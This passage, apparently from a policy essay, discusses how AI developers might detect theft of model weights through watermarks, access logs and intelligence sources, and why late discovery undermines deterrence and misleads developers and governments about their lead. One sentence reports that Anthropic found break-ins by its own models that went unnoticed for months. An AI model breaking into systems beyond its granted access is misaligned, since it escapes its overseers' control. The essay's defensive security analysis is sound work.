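A developer can mark the weights in advance. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark, a pattern of small changes to the weights that records when and where a copy was made. They could still read it without errors after training the model further. If each server holds a differently marked copy, investigators could tell from a recovered file which server it came from and roughly when, even if the logs had expired.

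Brown and colleagues did not test the watermark against someone deliberately trying to remove it, which a state would surely attempt. The developer also needs the stolen weights to read the mark, as Mistral had once Miqu was on the internet. If the thief only lets people talk to the model, the developer has to judge from its answers. A model trained by distillation can give very similar answers, so a resemblance won't settle whether the weights were stolen or the model was distilled. Even when the developer can read the watermark, it identifies the copy but not who took it.

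A rival's sudden progress might raise suspicion of theft, but it could have other causes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A company that goes from mediocre to excellent in a year may have had good ideas, hired well, distilled somebody else's model or stolen techniques rather than weights. A careful thief may also show no progress at all. For example, a state that uses the stolen model only for its own hacking has no product to compare.

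Better evidence might come from a defector, or from a spy with access as good as the Dutch had inside Cozy Bear's network. Such access is rare, though, and a state could keep the model in a small, isolated facility that few people know about. A defector might not come forward for years, and a claim that the state had the model would be hard to check without the file.

Even when an intelligence source correctly reports a theft, the agency may tell the developer nothing, or too little to act on, as happened when the FBI warned the Democratic National Committee. An agency with a source inside a foreign AI programme would have at least as much to protect as the FBI did.

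Otherwise, the developer may discover the theft by looking again at its own records. Google found Ding's uploads this way, and Anthropic found break-ins by its own models that it had overlooked for months. But the developer needs a reason to look and records that go back far enough. Every check is more useful if the company marks each copy of the weights and keeps access logs for years, starting before anything goes wrong. Logs of who opened the weights should be far smaller than logs of all network traffic, so storing them needn't be expensive.

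### What a late discovery costs

At 100 megabits per second, a terabyte can be transferred within a day, so all record of the transfer can disappear from the logs at once. If the thief has also left the network and abandoned the servers, investigators may be unable to attribute the theft even to a known activity cluster.

A government can't indict, sanction or threaten a thief it hasn't identified. If it identifies the thief years later, it can still punish them, but it can't undo the benefit they have had from the model. Meanwhile, other states may conclude that they could steal weights without being punished. A state that steals one model and suffers no consequences has good reason to try for the next, and it may still have the access it used the first time, because the developer didn't know there was anything to fix.

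The developer may also overestimate its lead. Suppose it believes its best model is nine months ahead of a rival's, and decides to spend three of those months on safety tests before releasing the next one. If the rival already has a copy of the best model, most of that lead is gone. The rival would still need enough chips to run the model and people who can improve on it, so it would not have caught up completely. But the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to train the model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, which would help the rival build its next one.

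Governments can make the same mistake. In December 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Faisal points out that an adversary who obtained these discoveries, through theft or its own research, could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data. A stolen copy of the right model might be enough to reproduce them. Officials scheduling the replacement of the old encryption would then be relying on a lead they had already lost.
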